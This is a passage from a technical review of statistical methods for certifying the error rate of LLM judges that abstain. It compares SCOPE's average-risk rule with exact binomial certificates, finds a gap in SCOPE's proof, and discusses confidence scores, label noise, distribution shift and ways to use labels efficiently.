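In any case, that standard deviation is inconsistent with the reported success rate. Without a shortlist, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement averaged 85%, four points above the 81% target. For a given standard deviation, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how often a quantity can fall that far below its mean, whatever its distribution. Even allowing for rounding, at most about 16% of the splits could have missed the target, but the reported success rate implies that 23.6% did. For Llama-3-8B with a simpler score, the reported success rate is too high instead of too low. Agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so at most about 31% of splits could have reached 81%, but the reported figure is 53.8%.

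The gain in coverage is also hard to explain for one of the confidence scores. This score averages the probabilities from the simulated annotators and takes the gap between the two highest-ranked answers. The shortlist uses the same averages and always keeps at least two answers here, since the top answer alone would be right far less than 90% of the time. The shortlist therefore changes neither the judge's pick nor its confidence, and the two methods can differ only in where they set the threshold.

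With this score on TL;DR, GPT-OSS-120B covered 52% of items at 83% agreement without a shortlist, and 63% at 87% agreement with one. Out of 100 items, about 43 of 52 verdicts would be correct without the shortlist, and about 55 of 63 with it. The 11 additional verdicts would have to include nearly 12 correct ones, which is impossible. Rounding can bring this down to just under 11, but then almost every additional verdict would have to be correct, even though the judge was less confident on these items. The results for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-8B have the same problem.

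Other scores in the study change when the judge considers only the shortlist, so for them a shortlist could improve the ranking and raise coverage. But the gain also appears where the shortlist changes nothing, so it must come partly from something else, and the paper's results do not show how much of the gain comes from each.

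## Guarantees that hold only on average

The main alternative to a certificate is a guarantee that holds only on average. It doesn't protect against an unlucky calibration set, but it lets the judge keep many more verdicts.

### How SCOPE chooses a threshold

SCOPE, which Badshah and colleagues published at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, aims for a guarantee of this kind.

1. Sort the calibration items from most to least confident.
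2. Go down the list and keep a running sum. Add −α for each verdict that agrees with the human label and 1 − α for each one that disagrees.
3. Set the threshold at the last point where the sum is at most −1. If there is no such point, abstain on everything.

At α = 0.10, a correct verdict adds −0.1 and an error adds 0.9, so nine correct verdicts offset one error. With k errors among m accepted items the sum is k − αm, and the rule becomes

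(k + 1)/m ≤ α.

In words, the observed error rate must be within the target after adding one imaginary error for the next item. With 100 accepted items, 9 errors give a sum of 9 − 10 = −1, which just passes. The exact binomial bound at δ = 0.10 permits only 5 errors.

| Accepted items | Errors allowed by SCOPE | Errors allowed by the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 52 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
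| 152 | 14 | 10 |
| 300 | 29 | 22 |

SCOPE's margin is 1/m, so quadrupling the number of accepted items cuts it to a quarter, while a certificate's margin only halves. SCOPE also doesn't stop at the first failure, so a few early errors, which can end a fixed-order search, only delay the point at which the sum reaches −1.

For the invented judge with error 0.02 + 0.12c, replacing the certificate's margin with 1/(nc) gives the typical coverage under the average rule.

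| Labels | Certificate | Average rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 50% |
| 200 | none | 60% |
| 500 | 45% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 65% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 66% |

The attainable coverage is 67%, so with 500 labels the sample-size loss falls from 22 points to about 3.

### Coverage with 50 to 1,000 labels

Badshah and colleagues measured how SCOPE's coverage depends on the number of labels, using a 10% target and 500 random splits per setting. The table shows mean coverage.

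| Judge and benchmark | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 18.9% | 22.3% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench | 46.7% | 54.9% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chatbot Arena | 25.9% | 32.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 47.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RewardBench | 79.5% | 84.3% | 87.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Chatbot Arena | 37.3% | 49.5% | 49.0% | 46.6% |
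| Qwen2.5-32B, MT-Bench | 35.4% | 42.8% | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RewardBench | 85.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Chatbot Arena | 38.0% | 47.1% | 51.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 36.0% | 44.2% | 49.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench | 74.3% | 84.9% | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 43.1% | 52.0% | 55.7% | 58.4% |

They conclude that 200 labels are enough for close to the maximum coverage, and that coverage at 200 is within 5–10% of its value at 1,000. For mean coverage, this holds in 11 of the 12 rows. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on Chatbot Arena, where coverage is 14% lower with 200 labels than with 1,000 (37.5% against 43.4%).

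Qwen2.5-14B is an exception to the trend on two benchmarks, where its coverage peaks at 100 labels and then falls. This may be because SCOPE chooses the loosest threshold that passes, and a very loose one is more likely to pass by luck when there are few labels.

The mean error on the remaining items rose from 6–8% with 50 labels to about 10% with 1,000, roughly as expected from the 1/m margin. On MT-Bench with 200 labels, Qwen2.5-14B accepts about 107 calibration items, which allows an error rate of 9.1%, and the measured rate was 9.0%.

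Two hundred labels are less adequate for a team that draws only one calibration set. At 60% coverage, the hypothetical judge accepts about 120 of the 200 calibration items, and its observed error on them has a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. SCOPE sets the threshold where the observed error nearly equals the target, so the true error varies by about the same amount from one calibration set to another.

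### How much coverage the weaker guarantee adds

Badshah and colleagues also compared SCOPE with the certified method of Jung and colleagues, on MT-Bench at a 10% target.

| Judge | Jung and colleagues' method | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.1% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.1% | 54.3% |

The two methods used different confidence scores, so the table does not isolate the effect of the guarantee. SCOPE's score was continuous, while the other method used the share of five simulated annotators who sided with the majority, which can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. This leaves three possible thresholds, and Badshah and colleagues explain that the certified search could in effect accept only the items with a unanimous vote. If the error among those is slightly too high, there is no stricter threshold to try, and the judge has to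 abstain on everything.

SCOPE's results at other targets allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between 54% and 17% coverage is due to the guarantee. For Llama-3.1-70B, coverage on MT-Bench falls from 54% at a 10% target to 7% at a 5% target. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.10, a certificate needs about 1.8 points more margin than SCOPE does. Interpolating between the two targets gives a certified coverage of around 37% with SCOPE's confidence score. By this estimate, the guarantee accounts for a little under half of the gap.

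The same problem affects the claim in the paper's abstract that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many judgments as simpler baselines. The figure matches a comparison with a baseline that keeps the observed error within the target and adds no margin. Qwen2.5-7B covered 10.2% of MT-Bench with that baseline and 24.6% with SCOPE. The baseline used the judge's raw probabilities as its confidence score. If both methods had used the same score, SCOPE's extra −1 could only have made the threshold stricter, so the whole gain must come from SCOPE's different confidence score.

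*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), the paper from which SCOPE takes its rule, offers a cleaner comparison. It applies the average rule and the exact binomial bound (δ = 0.05) to the same confidence scores, though for models that answer questions instead of judging answers. The table shows the share of all correct answers that each method accepted at a 10% target.

| Model and benchmark | Average rule | Exact bound |
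|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 60.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 88.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 96.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CommonsenseQA | 67.8% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 27.9% | 13.7% |

These differences come from using about 4,000 calibration labels on TriviaQA and 5,000 on CommonsenseQA. With 500 labels, the certificate's margin would be about three times as wide, so the 8-point difference for Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA could grow to more than 20 points. That is close to the 19-point difference for the invented judge.

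The comparison also overstates coverage under the exact bound, because the search in the published pseudocode tries every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, instead of stopping at the first failure. A valid fixed-order search on the same labels could never accept more and would often accept less.

Wang and colleagues extended the rule to a cascade of two models by keeping one sum for both and searching all pairs of thresholds. On CommonsenseQA, a cascade from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B covered 77.5% of questions at a 10% target with the average rule and 76.0% with the exact bound. At a 5% target, coverage was almost identical. When they calibrated each model separately with the average rule, the cascade missed its target, probably because the second model's threshold came from all the questions, while in the cascade it receives only those that were hard for the first model.

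### The gap in the proof

The proof of SCOPE's guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the next item are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Badshah and colleagues use n calibration items to choose a threshold, then state that the next item's expected contribution to the sum equals the expected average contribution of all n + 1 items at that threshold. The calibration items contribute at most −1 in total and the next item contributes less than 1, so the average is below zero and the error is within the target.

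The claimed equality does not hold in general. The items are exchangeable before anyone chooses a threshold, but the choice uses n of them and leaves one out, so the threshold fits the calibration items better than the next one. Wang and colleagues take the same step in their proof.

Both papers refer to the argument for conformal risk control, a method for limiting average losses. That argument, from *Conformal Risk Control* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), has an additional step. They first imagine a threshold computed from all n + 1 items, including the next one. This threshold treats every item alike, so under it the next item's expected loss does equal the average loss. They then show that the actual threshold, computed from n items, is at least as strict. If a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any item, the expected loss under the actual threshold is also within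 the target.

This last condition, called monotonicity, fails for a judge that abstains. A stricter threshold may remove an error, which lowers the sum by 0.9, or a correct verdict, which raises it by 0.1. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

The direction of the bias shows up when we hold out each of 501 labeled items in turn and calibrate on the other 500. Holding out an error slightly lowers the error rate of the rest, so the threshold becomes looser, while holding out a correct verdict makes it stricter. The judge therefore applies a slightly looser threshold to new errors than to new correct verdicts.

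For the invented judge the effect is small: at a 10% target, the average error is about 10.2%. A held-out error is accepted if it comes before the last point where the sum over all 501 items is at most −0.1, while a held-out correct verdict must come before the last point where the sum is at most −1.1. Near the judge's usual threshold the sum rises by about 0.08 per item, so these two points are about 12.5 items apart, with about 2.25 errors between them. Those errors add about 2.0, and the sum at the stricter point averages about −1.4. The total is therefore about +0.6, but the proof requires a negative total. Dividing by 501 items and by the coverage gives the excess error of 0.2 points.

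For a judge that can't meet the target at any threshold, the failure is much larger. Suppose a judge errs on 20% of items at every confidence level. In about 16% of label sets, the most confident verdicts happen to include few enough errors for the sum to reach −1, and SCOPE accepts some items. Whichever items it accepts, 20% of the accepted verdicts over all label sets are wrong, which is twice the theorem's limit of 10%.

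Only a rule that always abstains could provide that guarantee for every judge, because any set of labels that leads a rule to accept anything could also have come from this judge. A certificate avoids this problem by limiting how often a bad threshold passes, rather than the error among thresholds that pass.

### Why measured averages look better than the proof

Nearly all the measured averages stayed within the target. In the main SCOPE experiments, which had a 10% error target, mean error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also report averages within their targets, even with only 500 calibration items on CommonsenseQA.

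Such averages are good evidence for judges that can easily meet the target, but they can hide the failure of a weak one. The theorem concerns all accepted verdicts pooled, while the experiments average the error rates of separate splits. Wang and colleagues count a split with no accepted items as zero error. Under that convention, the judge that always errs on 20% of items would have a measured average error of only about 3%, because it abstains on everything in 84% of label sets.

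SCOPE's mean error of 5.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeBench may also be low because splits in which the judge accepted nothing were counted as having zero error. The coverage figures are consistent with this happening in about three-quarters of splits. If it did, the error in the remaining splits would average about 20%, twice the target.

### Repairing the average guarantee

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest making the loss monotone by replacing each item's loss at a threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This does not work for a judge that abstains. A correct verdict contributes −0.1 when accepted and 0 when not, so its highest loss is always 0. Correct verdicts then no longer offset errors, so the sum can never reach −1 and the judge always abstains.

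Another approach is to accept a weaker guarantee that holds only on average. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) bound how far the average loss can exceed the target when a rule uses n labels to choose among m thresholds. The excess is at most of the order of √(log m / n), and they prove that no faster rate is possible in general for the rule they study. The log m term appears because each extra threshold adds another chance that one will meet the target on the n labels by luck.

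With 100 thresholds, their formula gives an excess of 5.6 points for 1,000 labels and 8.0 for 500. For a judge, this excess applies to the loss per item, including items on which it abstains. Dividing it by the coverage gives the excess error among accepted verdicts. At 50% coverage and 500 labels, a 10% target would guarantee only that the error among accepted verdicts is at most about 26%. This is a worst-case figure, because the losses at different thresholds are independent in the counterexample they analyze, whereas neighboring thresholds for a judge accept nearly the same items.

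Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gets closer to the actual excess by measuring how much the result depends on any single item. Proofs of this type work for any rule that is stable, meaning that adding or removing one item hardly changes the average loss. Monotonicity is one way to ensure stability, but not the only one. For a classifier that abstains, he bounds the excess by

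2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places by which removing one item moves the threshold in the sorted list, and E[K] is its average. The excess is largest when the running error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of the list, so flat error curves cause trouble here too. For the invented judge with 500 labels, removing one error typically moves the threshold by about 11 places. The bound is then about 4 points, far above the roughly 0.1 points per item from the direct calculation.

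Angelopoulos therefore prefers to estimate the excess directly by resampling the calibration data. For each resampled set, the user leaves out one item at a time, recomputes the threshold, and compares the item's loss at that threshold with its loss at the full set's threshold. The user then subtracts the average difference from the target. This is simple to add to SCOPE, but no one has yet proved that the estimate is valid.

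He tested the method on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated excess was 0.6 points. The correction raised average accuracy from just under 90% to just above it. A certificate at δ = 0.10, using the same confidence score, was much more conservative, and its results varied more. For a judge with 40% coverage, an excess of 0.6 points per item would mean 1.5 points among accepted verdicts (0.6 / 0.4). The paper's bound on the accuracy of accepted predictions omits this division by coverage.

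*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) instead guarantees a limit on the expected share of errors among the accepted items in a batch, counting that share as zero when nothing is accepted. It enforces the limit using measures of evidence called e-values. A rule can meet this guarantee and still accept some items, because the frequent batches in which a poor judge accepts nothing offset its occasional bad ones. But the 20% judge would also count as safe if it rarely accepted anything.

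### Choosing between the two guarantees

In a summary for general readers, Badshah and colleagues describe a user who says "I am willing to tolerate at most 10% wrong decisions among those I accept". Most people who say this probably mean the decisions they will use, which all depend on one label set. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) says the average guarantee offers such a person "limited reassurance". *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the guarantee's clinical relevance for the same reason.

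For the invented judge, with 500 labels and a 10% target, the true error under the average rule would exceed 10% for nearly half of label sets and would be 12% or more for about one in ten. In return, people would review about 3,600 of every 10,000 items instead of 5,500.

If the verdicts only help a developer choose between two prompts, an error rate of 12% instead of 10% may matter little, and saving 1,900 reviews is worth more than the protection. If the verdicts decide which answers go into a training set or which model a company releases, the same threshold may apply to hundreds of thousands of items, and judging more items does not average out the error from a bad threshold.

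Frequent recalibration makes the average error more predictable, but only if the label sets are mostly new. If a team calibrates the invented judge on 50 independent sets of 500 labels, its average error across all of them has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. This could suit a company that runs many separate evaluations and cares about the total number of wrong verdicts, although the customers of each evaluation may care more about their own error rate. A team that adds 50 labels a month to the same 500 benefits much less, because chance errors in the original sample continue to affect each new calibration.

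The average rule is a poor choice for a weak judge, even with frequent recalibration, because such a judge tends to accept items only when the labels make it look better than it is. Before relying on the rule, a team should use separate labeled data to check that the judge clearly meets the target at some threshold.

Lowering the target is a poor substitute for a certificate. If the user of the invented judge sets SCOPE's target to 8% to keep the error below 10%, typical coverage falls to 46%, and the true error still exceeds 10% for roughly one label set in ten. A certificate gives about the same coverage and risk, but with a valid proof.

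## Other causes of abstention, and ways to recover coverage

Collecting more labels, or accepting a guarantee that holds on average, can recover only the coverage lost to having few labels. A judge may also abstain because its confidence score ranks its verdicts poorly, because some human labels are wrong, or because the calibration items differ from the items it later judges. More labels of the same kind do little to fix these problems.

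### Confidence scores that rank verdicts poorly

Suppose a judge errs on 14% of all items and the error target is 10%. If it were less confident in every wrong verdict than in any right one, it could keep 95.6% of its verdicts. If its confidence were random, the error would be 14% at every threshold and it could keep none. AUROC measures where a judge lies between these extremes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

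The invented judge with error 0.02 + 0.12c has an AUROC of about 0.67. Suppose a better score changed its error curve to 0.14c², which leaves the overall error at 14%. The AUROC would rise to 0.79 and the attainable coverage from 67% to 85%. With 500 labels, the judge would typically certify 76% coverage, compared with 45% using the old score and 67% using the old score with unlimited labels.

Differences of this size between scores do occur. Badshah and colleagues compared several scores for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench.

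| Confidence score | Judge runs per item | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the judge states in words | 1 | 0.450 |
| Agreement among five resampled verdicts | 5 | 0.464 |
| Agreement among five simulated annotators | 5 | 0.600 |
| Agreement between the two answer orders | 2 | 0.679 |
| Probability of the preferred answer | 1 | 0.704 |
| SCOPE's two-order entropy | 2 | 0.777 |

SCOPE's score corrects for judges that favor whichever answer comes first (or second). SCOPE shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities the judge gives to the same answer. If a judge gives an answer 95% when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, the average is 65%. A single run could have shown 95% confidence in a preference that depends on the order. SCOPE then computes the entropy of the average, which is highest at 50% and falls steadily in either direction. Ranking pairs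 by entropy is therefore the same as ranking them by how far the average is from 50%, so the improvement comes from the averaging. The score needs the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

Simulated annotators look worse in this table than in the original study, partly because Badshah and colleagues counted votes, while Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities. With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, the original method raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. AUROC still reached 0.705 when Jung and colleagues replaced the labels in the example preferences with random ones, so most of the gain came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real annotators. On TL;DR, the gain was smaller, from 0.731 to 0.755, and nearly all of it depended on the real labels.

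Training a score can help too, but it requires labels and computation. The trained score of Jin and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-72B's AUROC on AlpacaEval from 0.610 to 0.706, but the cascade containing that judge gained only about four points of coverage. If the roughly 3,000 training examples were used as calibration labels instead, they would raise the invented judge's typical coverage from 45% to about 60%. The trained score also needs a separate judge run for every subset of the example preferences, which makes 155 runs per item with five annotators and five examples each.

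In their web-search study, Badshah and colleagues trained scores on the same labels they used for calibration. The better of two trained scores raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44% at a 10% target, but lowered it on TriviaQA from 12% to zero at a 5% target. They used cross-validation, so each item's score came from a model trained without that item's label. The other calibration labels still affected the ranking, however, and the exact binomial argument does not cover that. Training on a separate set of labels would avoid the problem.

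Another option is to combine several judges into one score. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested this on RewardBench with 104 judges. Combining all of them gave accurate probabilities with 75 labels, while combining only the five most accurate took more than 300. The combination has to be simple, because seven judges with two possible verdicts each can produce 128 patterns, and 500 labels would give about four per pattern. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) found that simple weightings had lower error than a table of all patterns in 16 of 20 settings. Neither paper measured certified coverage, and labels used to fit the weights cannot also be used to certify the threshold.

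### Tied scores

A score that takes only a few values, such as a count of five votes, can also limit coverage, because a threshold must accept or reject all items with the same score together.

Suppose 200 of 500 calibration items have unanimous votes and the judge is wrong on 16 of them. At α = δ = 0.10, the exact bound allows at most 14 errors, so the judge certifies nothing. A finer score might have picked out 100 of those 200 items with five or fewer errors, which would pass. In SCOPE's comparison on MT-Bench, ties limited the certified method in this way.

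Averaging the probabilities instead of counting votes removes most ties without extra judge calls. If the judge returns only verdicts, random tie-breaking can still recover some coverage. Suppose the judge makes 8 errors on the 200 unanimous items and 27 on the next 150. The full set of 350 has too many errors to meet the bound, but the unanimous items plus a random third of the others would have about 17 errors in 250, within the 18 allowed. The guarantee remains valid because the random choice does not depend on the labels.

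### Wrong human labels

When a judge and a label disagree, the certification procedure counts an error by the judge, even if the annotator made the mistake. Let R be the judge's true error rate among accepted items and ε the share of labels that are wrong at random. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the observed error is

R(1 − ε) + (1 − R)ε = R + ε(1 − 2R).

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge with a true error rate of 10% appears to have an error rate of 14%. To appear to have a rate of 10%, it needs a true rate of 5.6%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, only a perfect judge would appear to meet a 10% target, and if more than 10% are wrong, even a perfect judge would appear to miss it.

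Badshah and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping calibration labels while keeping the test labels clean. The table shows SCOPE's mean coverage at a 10% target and the true error that the formula allows.

| Labels flipped | True error that appears as 10% | Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-32B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 24.8% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 81.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 1.5% | 15.4% |
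| 15% | none | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 20% | none | 0.1% | 0.0% |

With 5% of labels flipped, the true error was between 4.6% and 5.6% across the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, as the formula predicts.

Wrong labels also mean that a certificate needs more labels. When 5% of labels are wrong, the invented judge's attainable coverage falls from 67% to 30%. By the normal approximation, it typically certifies nothing until it has about 3,300 labels, compared with 233 when all labels are right.

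Badshah and colleagues consider this a desirable way to fail, since the judge abstains more but keeps its true error below the target. That is true of random label errors, the only kind they tested. Annotators and judges can also share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. If a judge errs on 12% of items and annotators make the same mistake on a third of those, the observed error is 8%, and the judge can appear to meet a 10% target when its true error is above it.

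The rule that defines a correct label can affect coverage as much as careless labeling. In the web-search study, Badshah and colleagues had Qwen3-14B check short factual answers and calibrated the same verdicts with different labels. On NQ-Open at a 15% target, coverage was 56% when a language model decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and 0% when the answer had to match the reference's words. Word matching marks a right answer in different words as wrong, so accepting it counts as an error by the judge. On PopQA the choice of rule made almost no difference.

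Rechecking only the items where judge and label disagree takes little work, but it slightly underestimates the judge's error because it misses items where both give the same wrong answer. If the judge's true error is 10% and 5% of the labels are wrong, the observed error after rechecking would be 9.5%. The bias grows if the people who recheck can see the judge's verdict and tend to defer to it.

### Several annotators or more items

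A team can use a fixed number of annotations to label more items or to get more annotations per item. The next table shows the invented judge's typical certified coverage with 2,500 annotations, assuming that annotators make independent random mistakes and the majority decides each item's label.

| Annotators per item | Items | Annotators never err | Each errs on 3% | Each errs on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
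| 1 | 2,500 | 58% | 34% | none |
| 3 | 833 | 51% | 49% | 22% |
| 5 | 500 | 45% | 45% | 37% |

If annotators made no mistakes, it would be better to label more items once each than to label fewer items several times. But even when annotators get only 3% of labels wrong, using three annotators per item works better than using one, although the same number of annotations then covers a third as many items. Single annotations would compare better if the target error rate were looser, because label errors would use up a smaller share of the allowed error.

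Many disagreements between annotators are differences of opinion, which affect calibration in the same way as mistakes. With a 90% target, about 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on the chatbot conversations that the cascade of Jung and colleagues decided. A judge that always picked the majority answer would therefore disagree with a single random annotator on about one item in ten. Each calibration label for that dataset came from one person, so a 90% target left the judge almost no room for its own errors. Majority labels would give it more room, but the certificate would then cover agreement with the majority instead of with an individual.

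### Calibration data that differ from later items

Badshah and colleagues also set thresholds on one benchmark and applied them to another. The table gives coverage and true error for Qwen2.5-32B at a 10% target.

| Calibrated on | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 50.6%, 10.0% | 67.4%, 3.5% | 50.5%, 9.0% |
| RewardBench | 98.0%, 19.3% | 98.2%, 9.8% | 97.7%, 20.3% |
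| Chatbot Arena | 56.2%, 10.7% | 71.3%, 3.8% | 55.2%, 9.9% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three benchmarks for this judge. A threshold set on RewardBench results in about twice the allowed error on the other two. A threshold set on MT-Bench keeps error within the limit on RewardBench but lowers coverage there by 31 points.

They conclude that thresholds transfer between benchmarks of similar difficulty, such as MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. All four judges they tested stayed within the target error rate when thresholds set on MT-Bench were applied to Chatbot Arena. In the other direction, three of the four exceeded the target, with error rates of up to 12.2%.

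A team can't rely on coverage to detect such a change. With the RewardBench threshold, coverage stayed at about 98% on all three benchmarks while the error doubled. Detecting the change requires new labels on accepted items, though not many if the change is large. With 100 such labels, a team could raise an alarm at 15 or more errors. The alarm would go off 92% of the time if the true error were 20%, and 7% of the time if it were exactly 10%. The remedy is to recalibrate on the new kind of item, which takes another full set of labels.

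### A second look before abstaining

A judge sometimes abstains because it lacks a fact it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the system searches the web when the judge is unsure whether an answer is correct. It adds the titles and snippets of the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The judge abstains only if it is still too uncertain.

The table shows some of Badshah and colleagues' results at a 20% target. Accuracy is the share of all items the judge gets right, before any abstention.

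| Judge, source of answers, benchmark | Accuracy without → with search | Coverage without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 47% → 84% | 4% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B, NQ-Open | 54% → 79% | 7% → 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 58% → 76% | 5% → 74% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-70B, NQ-Open | 62% → 69% | 7% → 32% |

Coverage rose most where the search brought accuracy close to or above 80%, since a judge that is right on 80% of items can accept every item at this target. On NQ-Open, the search reduced the minimum possible abstention for Qwen3-8B from 33% to 1%. For Qwen3-4B judging Llama-3.1-70B's answers, the minimum fell only from 23% to 14%.

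The figures with web search come from the uncorrected search over pairs of thresholds. Fully correcting for that threshold search lowers the 82% to 5%, slightly below the 7% without web search. A valid method with a smaller correction would probably give a result between 5% and 82%.

Most of the gain on HotpotQA may come from the second prompt itself rather than the web pages in it. Badshah and colleagues ran a control that used the second prompt without search results. At a 20% target, coverage was 5% with the first verdict alone, 57% with the empty second prompt and 74% with real results. They attribute the gain to the retrieved evidence and report coverage of at most 7% for the controls without it, but that figure leaves out the empty prompt. The prompt's wording may have made the judge less willing to accept unsupported answers. The evidence mattered more on TriviaQA, where coverage at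 a 10% target was 28%, 38% and 63% in the same three conditions. Trying another prompt first would be cheaper than adding a search engine.

When Qwen3-8B judged Llama-3.1-70B's answers on PopQA, coverage fell from 48% with three search results to 36% with nine. Searching also made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of items, depending on the benchmark.

The 1,000 calibration labels in these experiments came from a language model with reference answers, not from people. Teams that need human preferences can't get labels this cheaply. A web search also rarely shows which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, so rechecking such a comparison usually means sending it to a stronger judge.

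### Getting more from each label

The simplest improvement is to avoid labeling items that the judge will never accept. The error at a threshold depends only on the items above it, so labels on low-confidence items don't help certify it. If a team draws its 500 items at random from the most confident 60%, each threshold in that range has as many accepted items as it would with 833 labels drawn from all items. The invented judge's certified coverage then typically rises from 45% to 51%. The exact guarantee still holds because the labeled items above each threshold are a random sample of the items the judge would accept there. However, the team needs the judge's confidence on a large number of unlabeled items to set the 60% cut-off, and coverage can't exceed 60%.

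Concentrating labels near the expected threshold gains little. For the invented judge at 45% coverage, even the best division of labels among confidence levels would reduce the variance of the estimated error by only about 6%. Some levels would be overrepresented, so the count of errors would no longer follow a single binomial distribution. The team would need a bound for weighted data, or a separate bound for each level, and either could more than cancel the 6% gain.

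Active labeling uses the labels collected so far to choose the next item. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates two reasons for a judge's uncertainty. People may disagree about an item, or the judge may lack the information to predict how people would label it. More labels can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. Lail tested the method on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and sent a tenth of the pairs to experts. Ranking pairs by the second kind of uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking them by total uncertainty, but choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well.

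Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, tested seven ways of choosing items for humans to label and estimated the agreement between judge and humans up to 41% more precisely than with random sampling. Neither paper certifies a threshold. Items chosen this way are not a random sample of what the judge accepts, so the exact binomial bound does not apply to them. They can help improve a judge or its confidence score, and a fresh random sample can then certify the threshold.

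Adding labels and retesting until the judge passes also breaks the guarantee. If a team tests once with 500 labels and again with 600, using δ = 0.10 each time, the chance of a false certificate can be as high as 20%. Dividing a total δ of 0.10 between the planned tests keeps that chance at or below 10%.

Prediction-powered methods use a second model to predict, on many unlabeled items, whether the judge disagrees with people. They then correct the average prediction using the human-labeled items. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual disagreements, the variance falls by up to a quarter, which has the same effect as adding about a third more labels. For the invented judge with 500 labels, that would raise typical coverage from 45% to about 49%. The judge's own confidence would be a poor predictor, since it explains only about 1.4% of the variance among the items the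 judge accepts. For the related task of measuring a model's accuracy, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

The exact binomial bound works only for a simple count of errors, so it doesn't apply to a prediction-powered estimate. Bounds based on a normal approximation are valid only for large samples. Other bounds hold at any sample size, but they are usually wider and may cancel a gain of this size.

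Reviewing escalated items produces labels that a team can reuse if it also checks some accepted items. Labels from escalated items alone give no information about the error among accepted verdicts. Suppose the invented judge decides 4,500 of 10,000 items and people review the other 5,500. Checking a random 5% of the accepted items adds 225 labels, and a random 5% of the reviewed items supplies another 275 that already exist. Together they form a random sample of 500 from all the items, which is suitable for an ordinary certificate and requires only 225 new labels instead of 500. The two percentages must be equal, and reviewers should follow the same instructions for both groups without seeing the judge's verdict.

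### Finding the cause with a plot

A team can narrow down the cause by plotting the judge's observed error and its upper bound against coverage. The search stops where the upper bound first exceeds the target. The important measurement is how much further coverage can increase before the observed error also exceeds the target.

For the invented judge with 500 labels, the upper bound on error typically reaches the 10% target at 45% coverage, while the observed error reaches it at 67%. This 22-point gap estimates the coverage lost because the sample is small, and more labels can recover part of it. When the gap is small, more labels will gain little. The estimate is rough because the observed error varies between label sets.

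When the observed error is what limits coverage, its shape gives a clue to the reason.

| Observed error | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Well above zero even for the most confident items | Wrong labels, or a judge that is confidently wrong | Have several more people label a random sample of these items |
| Nearly flat | Confidence that ranks verdicts poorly | Compute the error curve with another score |
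| Moves in a few large steps | Tied scores | Count the distinct confidence values |
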